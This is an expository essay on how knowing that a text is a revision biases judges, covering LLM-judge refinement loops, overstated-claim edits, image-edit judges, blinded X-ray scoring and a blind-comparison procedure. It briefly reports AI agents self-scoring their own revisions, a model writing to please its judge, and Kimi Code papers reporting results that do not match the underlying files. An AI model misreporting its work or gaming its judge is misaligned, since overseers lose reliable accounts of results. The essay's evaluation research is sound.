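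A sample essay in the paper, about a student leading a choral speaking team, shows how small a change could raise a score. After the judge asked for deeper reflection, the next rewrite reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about trust and leadership at the end. The judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9. The following rewrite was identical, yet its score for depth fell to 8 and its score for detail fell from 9 to 7. The model's output was partly random, so one example proves nothing about the average, but it shows that a new round did not guarantee a higher score.

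Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the writer overrate the same superficial improvements because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge without the history was also the same model and its scores did not inflate. Something in the history mattered, possibly the weaker drafts, the information that the essay was a rewrite, or the evidence that the writer had followed the judge's advice.

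The earlier scores are less likely to have caused the rise. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added a note with a low earlier score, which they had drawn at random, ratings fell. In the essay experiment, the earlier scores were generally lower than the later ones, so a pull towards the earlier scores would have slowed the rise.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the writer and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds. The gap between the judge and the annotators appeared when both saw the same number of rounds, and was larger with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The revision label alone does not easily explain this, because a judge who sees three rounds knows that the essay is a rewrite, whatever the writer sees.

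The finding needs a direct test before anyone relies on it. Each setting had only 23 starting essays, and a gap that is significant in one setting but not in another does not prove that the settings differ. The effect was also weaker with GPT-4, where the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds too. Both models are now old, so the experiment is evidence that such a gap can occur, but weaker evidence that current judges have it.

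In later work on revision loops, it is also hard to tell better text from text that suits the judge. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a model revised patent drafts for nine inventions over four rounds. The LLM judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the model revised with the judge's feedback, and to 6.33 when it revised without that feedback. The additional 0.38 could come from useful advice or from writing to please that judge. The paper warns against assuming that professionals would see equal improvements.

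*LLM-REVal* (2025) had LLM reviewers score research papers before and after revision. The average score rose by 0.30 for 22 papers written by LLMs and by 0.36 for 35 papers written by people. But the reviewers had previously rejected these papers, and a low first score is partly bad luck, so the papers would probably have scored somewhat higher the second time even without changes. Having the reviewers score the same papers again, unedited, would show how much of the rise was due to chance.

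A loop can also make answers worse when the judge doesn't know what the answer should contain. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), feedback from a judge that lacked some of the necessary information left a set of 300 responses worse after each of three rounds. But on HaluEval, where the judge lacked only the source material, the loss of 0.037 was indistinguishable from the 0.030 lost in the control condition.

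### Edits that make a claim too strong

Some edits improve a sentence's style but damage its meaning. Deleting "may" from "The treatment may reduce pain in adults" makes the sentence shorter and more confident, but the evidence might not support the new claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested whether seven LLM judges respond to such edits. Some of the edits widened a claim to more people or situations, and others made it more certain. Three annotators read each original sentence with its edited version, and the judges' results cover the 246 edits that most annotators said made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed.

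The judges graded sentences one at a time. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each judge's threshold for a changed verdict so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, such as changes to formatting or word order. At these thresholds, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits on average, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the evidence.

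| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the observation | 37.9% |
| Restating one observation as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |

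The judges differed widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 changing its verdict on 56.1% of the harmful edits and Llama-4 Scout on 9.3%. All seven judges responded less to edits that made a claim more certain than to edits that made it broader.

The judges never saw the original next to the edit, but the paper has some indirect evidence on whether a before-and-after display would help. While building the test, the researchers gave another model both versions of each sentence and asked whether the second claimed more. It answered yes for 24.1% of the 957 edits that broadened a claim and 8.8% of the 794 edits that made one more certain.

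These rates are not directly comparable with the judges' results because the model had a different task. Annotators also hadn't confirmed those edits, so some of the intended overstatements may have been harmless. But 85% of the intended overstatements that annotators did check were real, so faulty edits probably explain only part of the misses.

Seeing both versions may help a model find a change without helping it judge the change. An earlier version of the test discarded any edit that the checking model did not consider an overstatement. The model rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more certain. Each time, it acknowledged the change in its note but wrote that the change did not matter.

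The study applies well to one common kind of revision, in which an editor removes qualifications while tightening the prose. A judge could easily reward the tighter style and overlook the lost "may". The study applies less well to a whole revised answer, which usually combines several edits, some good and some bad. The judges also received no revision label, so the study can't show whether calling an edit an improvement would make them overlook more.

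### A red box around an edited picture

Judges of image editing always see the picture before and after the edit. In the scoring part of their study, Huang and colleagues gave five judges the original picture, the instruction and the edited picture. They then added things to the edited picture that were not supposed to affect how well it followed the instruction. One was a red box around the edited area, which comes close to a direct test of attention. The table shows the average change in the editing quality rating, on a scale from 1 to 10.

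| Addition to the edited picture | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | VIEScore (on GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red box around the edit | −0.95 | −1.17 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.25 |
| Small sticker outside the edit | −1.06 | −1.41 | −0.88 | −1.26 | −0.82 |
| Caption with "Edited:" and the instruction | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 | +0.11 |

The box lowered every judge's rating, and a sticker placed away from the edit lowered the ratings even more. The box may have made the judges look more closely at the edit and find more flaws, but they may also have marked the pictures down simply for having foreign objects on them, which would be reasonable when rating visual quality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need human ratings of both versions to rule this out. Drawing the box around random unedited areas would also help to separate the effect of closer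 attention to the edit from the effect of adding an object to the picture.

The box lowered scores and also made the judges' rankings less like those of human raters, reducing the rank correlation by 0.086 on average across two benchmarks. A uniform penalty for an ugly red line would not have changed the rankings. The same test should be easier to interpret with text, because highlighting changed words does not spoil an essay the way a box spoils a picture.

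The caption is the closest thing in the study to a revision label, and its effect was small and inconsistent. This is weak evidence against a label effect in text, because the judges already knew the picture had been edited and the caption mostly repeated an instruction in the prompt.

These additions left the requested edit intact, so the scoring test can't show whether judges notice a worse edit. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this in a separate check. They gave three models the original picture, the instruction, the edited picture and an altered copy of the edited picture, and asked whether the alteration had affected the quality of the edit. In some copies they had restored the original content, which undid the edit completely.

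Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 88 of the 93 copies in which the requested change was missing, GLM-4V flagged 28 and GPT-4o mini flagged 3. However, GPT-4o mini flagged 83 of 93 copies in which the edited area was merely blurred.

In a written answer, the equivalent would be a second draft that reads as smoothly as the first but drops the correction a teacher requested. The picture results do not show that judges of text would miss the omission, and the gap between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggests that much would depend on the model. Even a good judge may find partial losses harder to catch. When Huang and colleagues undid only a quarter of the edit, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 46 of the 93 copies.

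## When a revision label is fair evidence of quality

People usually revise a text to improve it, and they often succeed. A teacher who rates a second draft higher because it is a second draft may therefore be using the evidence she has, including evidence of improvements she would miss in a hurried reading. An editor who finds "article_v1" and "article_v2" in a folder and has no time to open either should publish the second. When the label carries information, responding to it is a bias only if judges respond too strongly or in the wrong circumstances.

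### Weighing the label against a reading

A simple model shows how much weight the label deserves. Let $d$ be the true difference in quality between a revised text and its original. Across many revisions, suppose that $d$ follows a bell curve with average $m$ and variance $t$. The judge cannot observe $d$ directly. She reads both texts and gets an impression of the difference, $x$, which equals $d$ plus an error with average zero and variance $s$. The best estimate, meaning the one with the smallest squared error on average, is

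$$\hat{d} = \frac{s\,m + t\,x}{s + t}$$

This is a weighted average of $m$, which comes from the label, and $x$, which comes from the reading. Suppose revisions gain half a point on average ($m = 0.5$) and $t$ and $s$ both equal 1. If the judge finds no difference between the texts ($x = 0$), her estimate should be

$$\hat{d} = \frac{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0}{1 + 1} = 0.25$$

She noticed no improvement, but she knows that revisions usually bring one and that she could have missed it. A closer reader, with $s = 0.25$, should add only 0.1, and someone who skims, with $s = 4$, should add 0.4. The label never justifies adding more than $m$, however poorly someone reads. So if a label raises ratings by more than that kind of revision improves texts, its effect is too large.

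The label helps less when the judge only has to pick the better text. With these numbers, a judge who ignores the label and picks whichever text reads better is right about 77% of the time. If she uses the label, she picks the revision unless it reads at least half a point worse, and she is right about 79% of the time. If revisions are no better on average, favoring the revision in this way lowers her success rate from 75% to 73%.

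### What the judge can see

A judge who can see that two texts are identical should ignore the label. She reads the difference between them without error, so $s = 0$ and the formula reduces to $\hat{d} = x = 0$, whatever the value of $m$. She may still be unsure how good the text is, but any mistake she makes about one copy applies equally to the other. The graduate students who compared identical answers for Xu and colleagues were very close to this position. The label also can't justify the preference for an identical revision in *The Revision Bias*, provided that participants could tell that nothing had changed. People tasting two gummy bears can't be as sure that the two are identical, because a slight difference in flavour is easy to miss.

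In most tests of how a revision note affects LLM judges, the judge sees one answer at a time. The experimenter knows that nobody revised the answer, but the judge can't find out. A higher score shows that the label had an effect, but not that the judge reasoned badly, because the judge could reasonably have believed the false label.

The label also means something different when a judge sees only one text. The average gain $m$ compares a revised text with its own original, but this judge needs to know how revised texts compare with texts in general. People often revise texts that were weak to begin with. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, papers went back for revision only if their average review score was below 6. The 22 LLM-written papers that went back rose to an average of 6.09, still below the 6.21 average for all LLM-written papers at first submission. A reader who saw "revised" on one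 of them should have lowered her estimate of its score, even though revising had raised it. For papers written by people, the label would have been a slightly positive sign, since the revised papers averaged 6.02 and all first submissions averaged 5.94.

### Choosing a text and measuring revision

An editor who has to choose one version to publish should use every available clue to quality, including the revision label. But when a researcher collects ratings to find out whether revising helps, a judge who assumes that it does biases the ratings toward that conclusion.

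Suppose revising actually changes nothing on average, but the judge believes that $m = 0.5$ and weighs the label as the formula recommends, with $s = t = 1$. Her readings average zero over many pairs, so her ratings of the difference average 0.25. Adding pairs doesn't help. With 1,000 of them, the researcher would report a gain of 0.25 with a margin of error of about 0.04, and would conclude with confidence that revising works. In general, if the true average gain is $\delta$, the ratings average

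$$\frac{s\,m + t\,\delta}{s + t}$$

which is correct only if the judge's belief was correct already. A refinement loop that made answers half a point worse would appear to do no harm, since the formula gives zero for $\delta = -0.5$.

The assumption that revisions are better can also be counted twice. Suppose the judge found two answers equal on reading but gave the revision an estimated gain of 0.25. A developer mistakes this estimate for independent evidence and averages it with his own belief that revisions gain half a point. His estimate becomes $(0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375$, although neither of them has noticed any improvement.

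A sounder arrangement is for the judge to assess only the answer's text and for the decision-maker to add what is known about revisions afterwards, once and openly. This usually means hiding revision status from the judge, which has its own drawbacks. Subtracting the label's contribution to the rating later is impractical because it requires knowing the judge's $m$, $s$ and $t$, and labels that affect an LLM judge's verdict seldom appear in its output.

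The label also misleads a judge who uses the wrong $m$. If she assumes an average gain of 0.5 but the revisions she is rating lose 0.2 on average, her estimates will average 0.15, which is 0.35 too high. Readers who distrust the reviser are in effect using a lower $m$, and they may be right to. Whether a label deserves any weight therefore depends on how much that kind of revision improves texts, as rated by judges who did not know which text was the revision.

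### Blind ratings by finance professionals

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) comes closest to meeting that requirement. A panel of finance professionals read three LLM answers to each of a set of questions about listed companies, such as what T-Mobile US's average profit margin had been over five years. They picked the best answer to each question and wrote comments. An LLM then rewrote the winning answer twice, once by following the comments and once by inferring, from the panel's choice alone, why that answer had won.

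A new group of 100 professionals rated the original and both rewrites from 1 to 10. The three versions appeared side by side in random positions, and the raters did not know how each was produced. The 500 evaluations covered 50 questions. The originals averaged 6.87, the rewrites based on comments 7.33, and those based on votes 7.29. So $m$ is 0.46 for the comment-based rewrites and 0.42 for the vote-based ones, with a Cohen's d just over 0.2 for both.

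The average doesn't show how often rewriting failed to improve the text. The original had the highest mean rating on 18 of the 50 questions, so each kind of rewrite was rated lower than the original on at least those 18. With about ten ratings per question, chance will have decided some of these results, but a judge who always trusted the label would have picked the worse text fairly often.

Rewriting helped weak answers most. The lowest-rated originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessary restructuring that diluted specific content. Part of the pattern probably arises because some of the high ratings were luck and an answer near 10 has little room to improve, so the true loss for excellent answers is likely smaller than 2.2. Still, a judge who can see that the original was excellent should assume an $m$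 much smaller than 0.46, and perhaps a negative one.

The results also varied by type of question. When the model followed the comments, scores rose from 6.75 to 7.48 for answers about financial performance but fell from 7.73 to 7.22 for answers about compliance and legal matters. The compliance answers started higher, so the difference may have had little to do with their subject.

All these figures measure how good an answer seemed to readers with relevant but not specialised knowledge. According to the paper, the method is less suitable where facts and figures need precise checking, because a rewrite can introduce false claims. The 50 questions were those on which the first panel had agreed most about the winner, so the gain could differ where experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

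### Revisions with checkable answers

The estimate drops to about zero when a computer can check the answers, at least for older models. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that partly tests whether an LLM judge's criticism helps another model improve its work. The model answered a question in mathematics, programming or instruction following. The judge rated and criticised the answer, and the model could rewrite it up to nine times. Most of the final scores came from matching the correct answer, running the code or checking automatically that the model had followed the instructions, so a revision label couldn't affect them.

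An answer drawn at random from the sequence of drafts did about as well as the first answer. This comparison could miss a modest change, because the pool includes the first answer and the models often made few revisions. Zhou and colleagues also compared the answer the judge finally selected with the first answer and with the judge's pick from ten separate attempts. Refinement did not clearly beat both alternatives on any dataset.

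They read more than 100 refinements to see what went wrong. Some judges gave high scores to answers that were easy to follow but contained mistakes, so the scores didn't prompt the model to correct them. Others criticized the style of correct answers, and the model sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The models were from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 generation or older, so newer ones may revise more successfully. The result still shows that an $m$ estimated from business briefs can be quite wrong for a mathematics problem.

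### When the reviser keeps the score

Studies in which an LLM scores revisions usually report larger gains, but they are weaker evidence about $m$. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents carried out research projects and wrote 117 papers. Each agent reviewed its own work and revised it if the score fell below a threshold, for up to three rounds per stage. The table shows how the scores changed when the agents revised the written papers.

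| Agent | Improved | Unchanged | Declined | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43% | 34% | 23% | 0.0 |
| Codex | 64% | 29% | 7% | +1.5 |
| Kimi Code | 61% | 34% | 5% | +1.6 |

Revising at this stage improved scores in most rounds for two of the three agents. The paper's claim that it tends to leave scores unchanged or lower them fits only Claude Code. When revising research ideas, Claude Code and Kimi Code improved their scores in every round.

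The agent that made a revision also scored it, so these figures are neither blind nor independent. Some of the rise would probably have occurred anyway, as with the rejected papers in *LLM-REVal*, because an agent revised only after a low score. Kimi Code is also a poor judge of whether revising improved its papers, because Zhang and colleagues found that 77% of them reported results or settings that did not match the underlying files.

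Human annotators provided only a partial independent check of the gains of 0.30 and 0.36 in *LLM-REVal*. They examined the 22 revised papers by LLMs, but not the 35 by people. For each problem that the LLM reviewers had raised, they found the relevant passages in both versions and judged whether the revision was better. They found an improvement for 81 (47%) of the 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed, which is evidence that revising did some good. But they looked only at passages connected to a complaint, so they would have missed new faults elsewhere, and they gave no overall score to compare with the 0.30.

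Another result from the same paper suggests that style accounts for some of the gain. When an LLM polished the wording of 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94. A full revision raised scores by 0.36 points, but on a different set of papers, so the comparison is rough. The human annotators also disagreed with the LLM reviewers about quality in general. In 15 pairs where the reviewers had strongly favoured the LLM-written paper, the annotators preferred the human-written one 57% of the time and the LLM-written one 33% of the time.

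*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) had already noted the gap between fluency and quality in a study of self-refinement in translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning. Refinement made outputs more fluent and easier to understand, but it also made the models favour their own work more. Similarly, when a judge has seen the earlier drafts, essay scores that rise from round to round may not reflect better writing.

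*Vibe Patenting* compares an LLM judge with one patent attorney, who scored drafts on the same five criteria, giving 22 matched pairs of scores. The middle column shows how much higher the judge's scores were on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Judge minus attorney | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Withstanding patent office objections | +1.58 | 0.04 |
| Strength of the claims | +0.06 | 0.10 |
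| Strength of the technical disclosure | +3.41 | 0.62 |
| Quality of the figures | +2.61 | 0.83 |
| Readiness for filing | +1.57 | 0.21 |
| Overall | +1.85 | 0.72 |

The judge's low correlations with the attorney are a more serious problem for measuring revision than its generous scoring. If the judge adds 1.85 points to every draft, the excess cancels out when a researcher subtracts the first draft's score from the last. But a draft the judge scores higher for its claims may be no better in the attorney's opinion. The two agreed well about which drafts had better figures, so a gain there is more believable. With only 22 pairs, the correlation of 0.10 for claims is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.5, and another attorney might have scored the drafts differently.

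The patent scores and the blind ratings do share one pattern: better first drafts gained less from revision. Revising without the judge's feedback added 0.90 points to patent drafts that started at 5.43, but only 0.47 points to drafts that the model had reasoned about for longer, which started at 6.26. Readers who know that a strong model revised its own draft should therefore expect a smaller improvement if the draft was careful than if it was quick.

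### How much a label could reasonably add

With the finance professionals' figure of $m = 0.46$ and a judge whose reading errors have the same variance as the true differences, a fair label effect would be 0.23 points on a ten-point scale. In the main results of Xu and colleagues, the note that called an answer "carefully revised" raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 0.77 points. No amount of uncertainty could justify a rise that large with this $m$. Their other analysis implies a rise of at most 0.38 points. A rise of 0.38 would be fair only if the variance of the judge's reading errors were nearly five times the variance of the true differences.

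The comparison is loose because the note also mentioned professional refinement, which might justify a larger $m$ than a rewrite by an LLM. But many of the answers were to exam questions with a correct solution, and the evidence from JETTS suggests that $m$ is near zero for those.

The judge's behaviour did match the model in one respect. A judge should rely on the label more when it finds the text hard to assess, and the note affected ratings of answers about graduate-level science more than ratings of answers about school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B may therefore have adjusted its reliance on the label in the right direction while giving it too much weight throughout.

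A revision label can deserve more weight if someone has already discarded the failed revisions. Suppose revisions neither help nor harm on average ($m = 0$, $t = 1$), but a reviewer with $s = 1$ keeps only those that seem better to her than the original. The revisions she keeps will be 0.56 points better on average, so "revised and accepted" is evidence of quality even though "revised" alone is not. The size of this advantage depends on the reviewer ignoring the label. If she believes that revisions gain half a point and accepts any that seem less than half a point worse, she will keep 64% of them instead of 50%, and their average advantage will fall to 0.42.

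## What happens when revision status is hidden

Hiding which text is the revision can change the winner as well as the margin. Suppose a judge scores an original and its revision and prefers the one with the higher score. Each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the revision is truly better by $\Delta$ and its label adds $L$ points, it wins with probability

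$$P(\text{revision wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta + L}{1.5\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two scores contains both errors. The table shows how often the revision wins if the label adds 0.5 points. These inputs are invented.

| True change in quality | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
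|---|---|---|---|
| Better by 0.1 | 52% | 61% | 43% |
| Worse by 0.3 | 44% | 54% | 35% |

The slightly worse revision loses most comparisons when its status is hidden, but labelling it as a revision makes it win most of them. The same happens with any revision that makes a text worse by less than half a point.

More careful scoring does not help if the label still adds half a point. When the scoring error drops from 1.5 points to 0.5, the worse revision wins 34% of blind comparisons but 61% of labelled ones.

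Blind testing takes more work. To have an 80% chance of showing that the better revision's 52% differs from an even split, a researcher would need about 5,500 comparisons, compared with about 160 for the labelled figure of 61%. Labelled testing is much faster, but most of the effect it detects comes from the label.

### X-rays in known and hidden order

For decades, rheumatologists have compared how X-rays are scored when the reader knows their order and when the order is hidden. In a trial of an arthritis drug, they score the joint damage on X-rays from the start and the end, and subtract one score from the other. Readers know how the disease usually develops, so the date works much like a revision label, except that they expect the later X-ray to look worse.

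In *Reading radiographs in chronological order, in pairs or as single films* (van der Heijde, Boonen and colleagues, 1999), two observers scored the films of 10 patients in one study and 12 in another. The 12 patients had four sets of films, taken a year apart. When the observers knew the order of the films, the average damage score rose by 15.9 points. It rose by 8.3 when they scored films singly and by 8.5 when they scored the right and left sides together. The scores given in known order also suggested that the damage kept growing steadily, while those from the other two methods suggested that it levelled off after the first year.

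That comparison changes two things at once, because a reader who follows a patient's films in order also sees the earlier damage. The study of 10 patients helps separate the two effects because it included pairs whose order was hidden. Its measure of sensitivity to change was 0.39 when readers knew the order, 0.22 when they saw pairs in hidden order, and 0.24 when they saw single films. Seeing both films without knowing their order gave no advantage over seeing single films, but ten patients are too few to be sure.

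*Clinical trials in rheumatoid arthritis* (1997) reports a much larger comparison, using films from 284 patients in an Italian trial called GRISAR. Three radiologists agreed on a score for every joint under each of three methods: single films, pairs in hidden order and pairs in known order. Known order again gave the highest average progression. The paper attributes 17% of the variation in erosion counts and 21% of the variation in damage scores to knowing that two films came from the same patient, but less than 10% to knowing which came first. The same radiologists scored in separate sessions, so some of this variation may come from their own inconsistency.

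Trial designers also want to know which method detects a drug's effect with the fewest patients, and on this the evidence conflicts. In the GRISAR data, known order required 38.5% more patients than hidden-order pairs for erosions and 11.8% more for damage. *Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency* (2014) reached the opposite conclusion with 62 patients followed for 11 years. Known order added 0.4 points a year to an average rise of 3.8 but lowered the standard error from 0.35 to 0.30. Because the required sample grows with the square of that error, a trial would need about 27% fewer patients:

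$$1 - \left(\frac{0.30}{0.35}\right)^2 \approx 0.27$$

The two studies used different scoring systems. One had two films per patient and a single agreed score, while the other had five films per patient and two independent readers. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so neither figure is much help in estimating how much a study of essays would lose by blinding its raters.

### Real information in the order

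Readers who know the order of the images may give higher progression scores because they are biased or because they notice real changes they would otherwise have dismissed. In *Detecting radiological changes in rheumatoid arthritis that are considered important*, Bruynesteyn, van der Heijde and colleagues (2002) compared readers' scores with an international panel's judgment of whether a patient's joints had deteriorated enough to justify a change of treatment. With the Sharp/van der Heijde scoring method, readers who knew the order detected 60% of the cases with such deterioration, against 20% for readers who did not. The readers who knew the order also correctly identified 88% of the patients without important deterioration.

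A lower detection threshold explains much of the gain. The threshold, the smallest change that stood out from disagreement between readers, fell from 13.8 points to 5.0 when readers knew the order, because they disagreed less. But the panel was judging deterioration over time, so it presumably knew the order too. If so, some of its agreement with the readers could reflect a shared expectation.

Landewé and van der Heijde (2005) suggest that knowing the order of the films gives readers the confidence to record subtle changes. They explain that the resulting bias should cancel in a trial that compares two drugs, because readers who don't know which patient took which drug should exaggerate the damage equally in both groups. But they consider hiding the order essential when the question is whether joints have healed at all, because readers who know the order will interpret accidental differences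 between films according to what they expect.

Likewise, a developer comparing two revision methods can label both sets of answers "revised" and still learn which method is better, if the label raises both sets of scores equally and the scores stay well below the maximum. To learn whether revising helps at all, the developer needs scores from judges who don't know which answers were revised. In the COBRA arthritis trial, which used known order, the rules "forbade" negative scores, which would have indicated healing. A revision loop that lets the judge choose only between "improved" and "unchanged" has the same defect, because the judge can't report that an answer got worse.

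### Asking which is better instead of what improved

Even when the order of two images is hidden, asking which came first can bring back readers' expectations. *Expert agreement confirms that negative changes in hand and foot radiographs* (van der Heijde, Landewé and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which seven experienced readers examined 64 pairs of images, each showing one joint at two times, with the order hidden. Some joints had deteriorated and others had healed. At least five of the seven readers agreed on which image looked better in 77% of the pairs, but on which came first in only 58%.

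In the next exercise, the readers saw the whole hand or foot. They first said whether the difference between the images of a joint was healing or deterioration, and then which image looked better. The researchers combined the second answer with the true order of the images to determine whether each joint had healed or deteriorated. By that standard, 28 joints had healed. When asked directly, the panel had called only nine of these healed and eight deteriorated, and had reached no majority on the other 11. It called none of the 21 deteriorated joints healed.

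The readers had just been trained thoroughly in the signs of healing, so the pattern can't be explained by their not knowing that healing was possible. When the image left them unsure, they may have assumed that the disease had followed its usual course. A teacher asked "Did the student improve this answer?" could make the same kind of assumption about revision. She has less reason to if she is asked "Which of these answers is better?", and the researcher can record afterward which answer came first.

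### Blind ratings in journals and drug trials

Blind judges sometimes find that revision helped. Goodman and colleagues (1994) had assessors rate manuscripts from the *Annals of Internal Medicine* from before or after peer review and editing, without telling them which stage they were reading. The later versions were better on 33 of 34 aspects of reporting quality. A label cannot explain that result, but the count does not measure how large the improvements were. The aspects also overlap, so a paper that explains its methods more clearly probably gains on several at once. The revisers were experienced editors and reviewers, so the result is weak evidence about how well a student or a model revises alone.

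Drug trials offer more evidence, since assessors who know which treatment a patient received also know what result they are supposed to find. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pools earlier comparisons of trials with and without blind assessors. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, it gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64. If blind assessors found that a drug multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded ones would on average report about 0.51, a much larger benefit. When the analysis mixed subjective and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, or practically no difference.

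Trials with unblinded assessors may also be worse in other ways, so a stronger design has blind and unblinded assessors rate the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) reports one such study of subjective ratings on a scale. Unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.4). The other review gives 0.23 with nearly the same interval, so both probably rely on the same study and should not count as two confirmations.

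The size of the bias varies. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews put the exaggeration between 27% and 68%, depending on the type of outcome. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that even the direction of the bias is unpredictable for subjective outcomes. A researcher therefore can't correct labelled ratings by subtracting a standard amount.

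### AI answers with and without a revision note

Kapetanovic and colleagues compared their short revision note with the longer one, which included an earlier score, by having GPT-4.1 rate one creative-writing answer 100 times under each condition. They chose this answer because the longer note had a strong effect on it. It averaged 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with the short note, and 4.36 with the longer one. Since 5 was the maximum, the short note could not have raised the score, and one hand-picked answer can't show how common such a drop is.

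Another part of their study used real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an earlier classifier had put in the wrong category. The revision note made almost no difference on this task. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 messages (21.62%) without the note and 51 (22.97%) with it. When the note also gave the earlier, wrong category, it corrected only 25, about half as many.

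These results fit poorly with Xu and colleagues' finding that the note "carefully revised" raised ratings by three quarters of a point on Llama-3.1-8B. However, their note praised the revision, and they used a different judge model. Measuring how often hiding the label changes which draft wins would require judging real originals and revisions both with and without the label.

### Telling the judge to ignore the label

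Telling the judge to ignore the label would be easier than removing it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1, using a single summary. In one, they asked the judge to work through each criterion before scoring, and in the other, they explicitly warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tested both only against the longer note, so the results do not show whether a warning would cancel the effect of the word "revised" alone.

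| Instruction | Score without note | Score with note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither remedy reduced the drop. The warning raised the scores with the note from 3.817 to 4.043, but it raised the scores without the note by about as much. A developer who looked only at the scores with the note could easily have concluded that the warning worked, because they had risen past the pass mark of 4 and closer to the original 4.245.

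The warning stopped the judge from responding to the size of the earlier score. Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. Even with the warning, the judge still marked the answer down when the note was there.

The warning worked better on the messages. The researchers supplied a false earlier category for 219 cases that the earlier classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49% without a warning, but only to 74.43% with one. With the warning, seven of the 163 cases it had judged correctly without the note still changed to the false category, though other changes offset them. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help.

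A judge's ratings may drift less when it chooses among three categories than when it chooses a number, but the two tests differ in too many ways to confirm this. A warning is worth trying if the judge has to see the revision label. Otherwise, deleting the label is safer and avoids having to test whether the judge followed the warning.

### A procedure for blind comparison

The following procedure suits people and LLM judges, with small differences.

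1. **Remove the labels and their traces.** These include headings, file names, version numbers, tracked changes and phrases such as "as you suggested" or "sorry for the earlier mistake". The same cleaning has to apply to both texts, or the cleaned one may stand out.
2. **Score each text separately and in random order.** An LLM judge needs a new conversation for each score, so that the other draft and its score are no longer in view. With people, different raters should read the two versions, since a rater who meets the second one will recognise it.
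3. **Mix in some checks.** Scoring the same text twice shows how much scores vary by chance. Adding false labels to some texts in a separate round shows whether this judge responds to labels at all.
4. **Repeat the comparison with true labels, and report both results.** The blind result estimates the improvement. The difference between the two estimates what the label adds for these texts and this judge.

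In the GRISAR study, single films gave more variable results than pairs did, and the same may be true of drafts scored separately. If the scores are too noisy, the alternative is to show both drafts together without labels, in both orders. The effect of order needs its own check. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues studied position bias in 15 LLM judges with more than 150,000 evaluations. They separately measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on the same prompt and whether it keeps that verdict when the answers swap places. Without the first measure, an inconsistent judge could seem to favour a position.

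The first step, deleting traces of revision, can damage the text. If an answer begins with an apology, readers of the finished version will see it too and may reasonably dislike it. Deleting the apology makes the comparison a fairer test of revision but a less accurate test of the answer readers will get. One solution is to delete traces only for the blind round and have someone else check that no content was lost.

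Hiding revision status always leaves some traces. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), a journal sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers and removed the author and institution names from one copy. The blinding worked for 73% of the reviewers. Revision status may be easier or harder to hide than a name, but a similar failure rate would not ruin a comparison. If 27% of judges in the invented example recognise the revision and respond as if it were labelled, the revision that is worse by 0.3 wins 47% of the time instead of 44%. About 60% of the judges would have to recognise the revision for it to win half of its comparisons.

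After judges have scored the texts, researchers can ask them which one they thought was the revision. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for clues. A correct guess doesn't prove that the blinding failed, because a judge who assumes the better text is the revision will guess right whenever revising has helped. Asking judges for their reasons is more useful, because it distinguishes those who saw a label such as "corrected version" from those who found one text clearer.

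### Checking whether a requested change was made

A blind judge can say which answer is better but not whether the writer made the requested changes. Suppose a teacher asks a student to revise a draft to explain why there isn't an eclipse every month, and the student tidies the prose but doesn't add the explanation. The second draft may fairly win a blind comparison because it reads better, but the teacher would still want to send it back.

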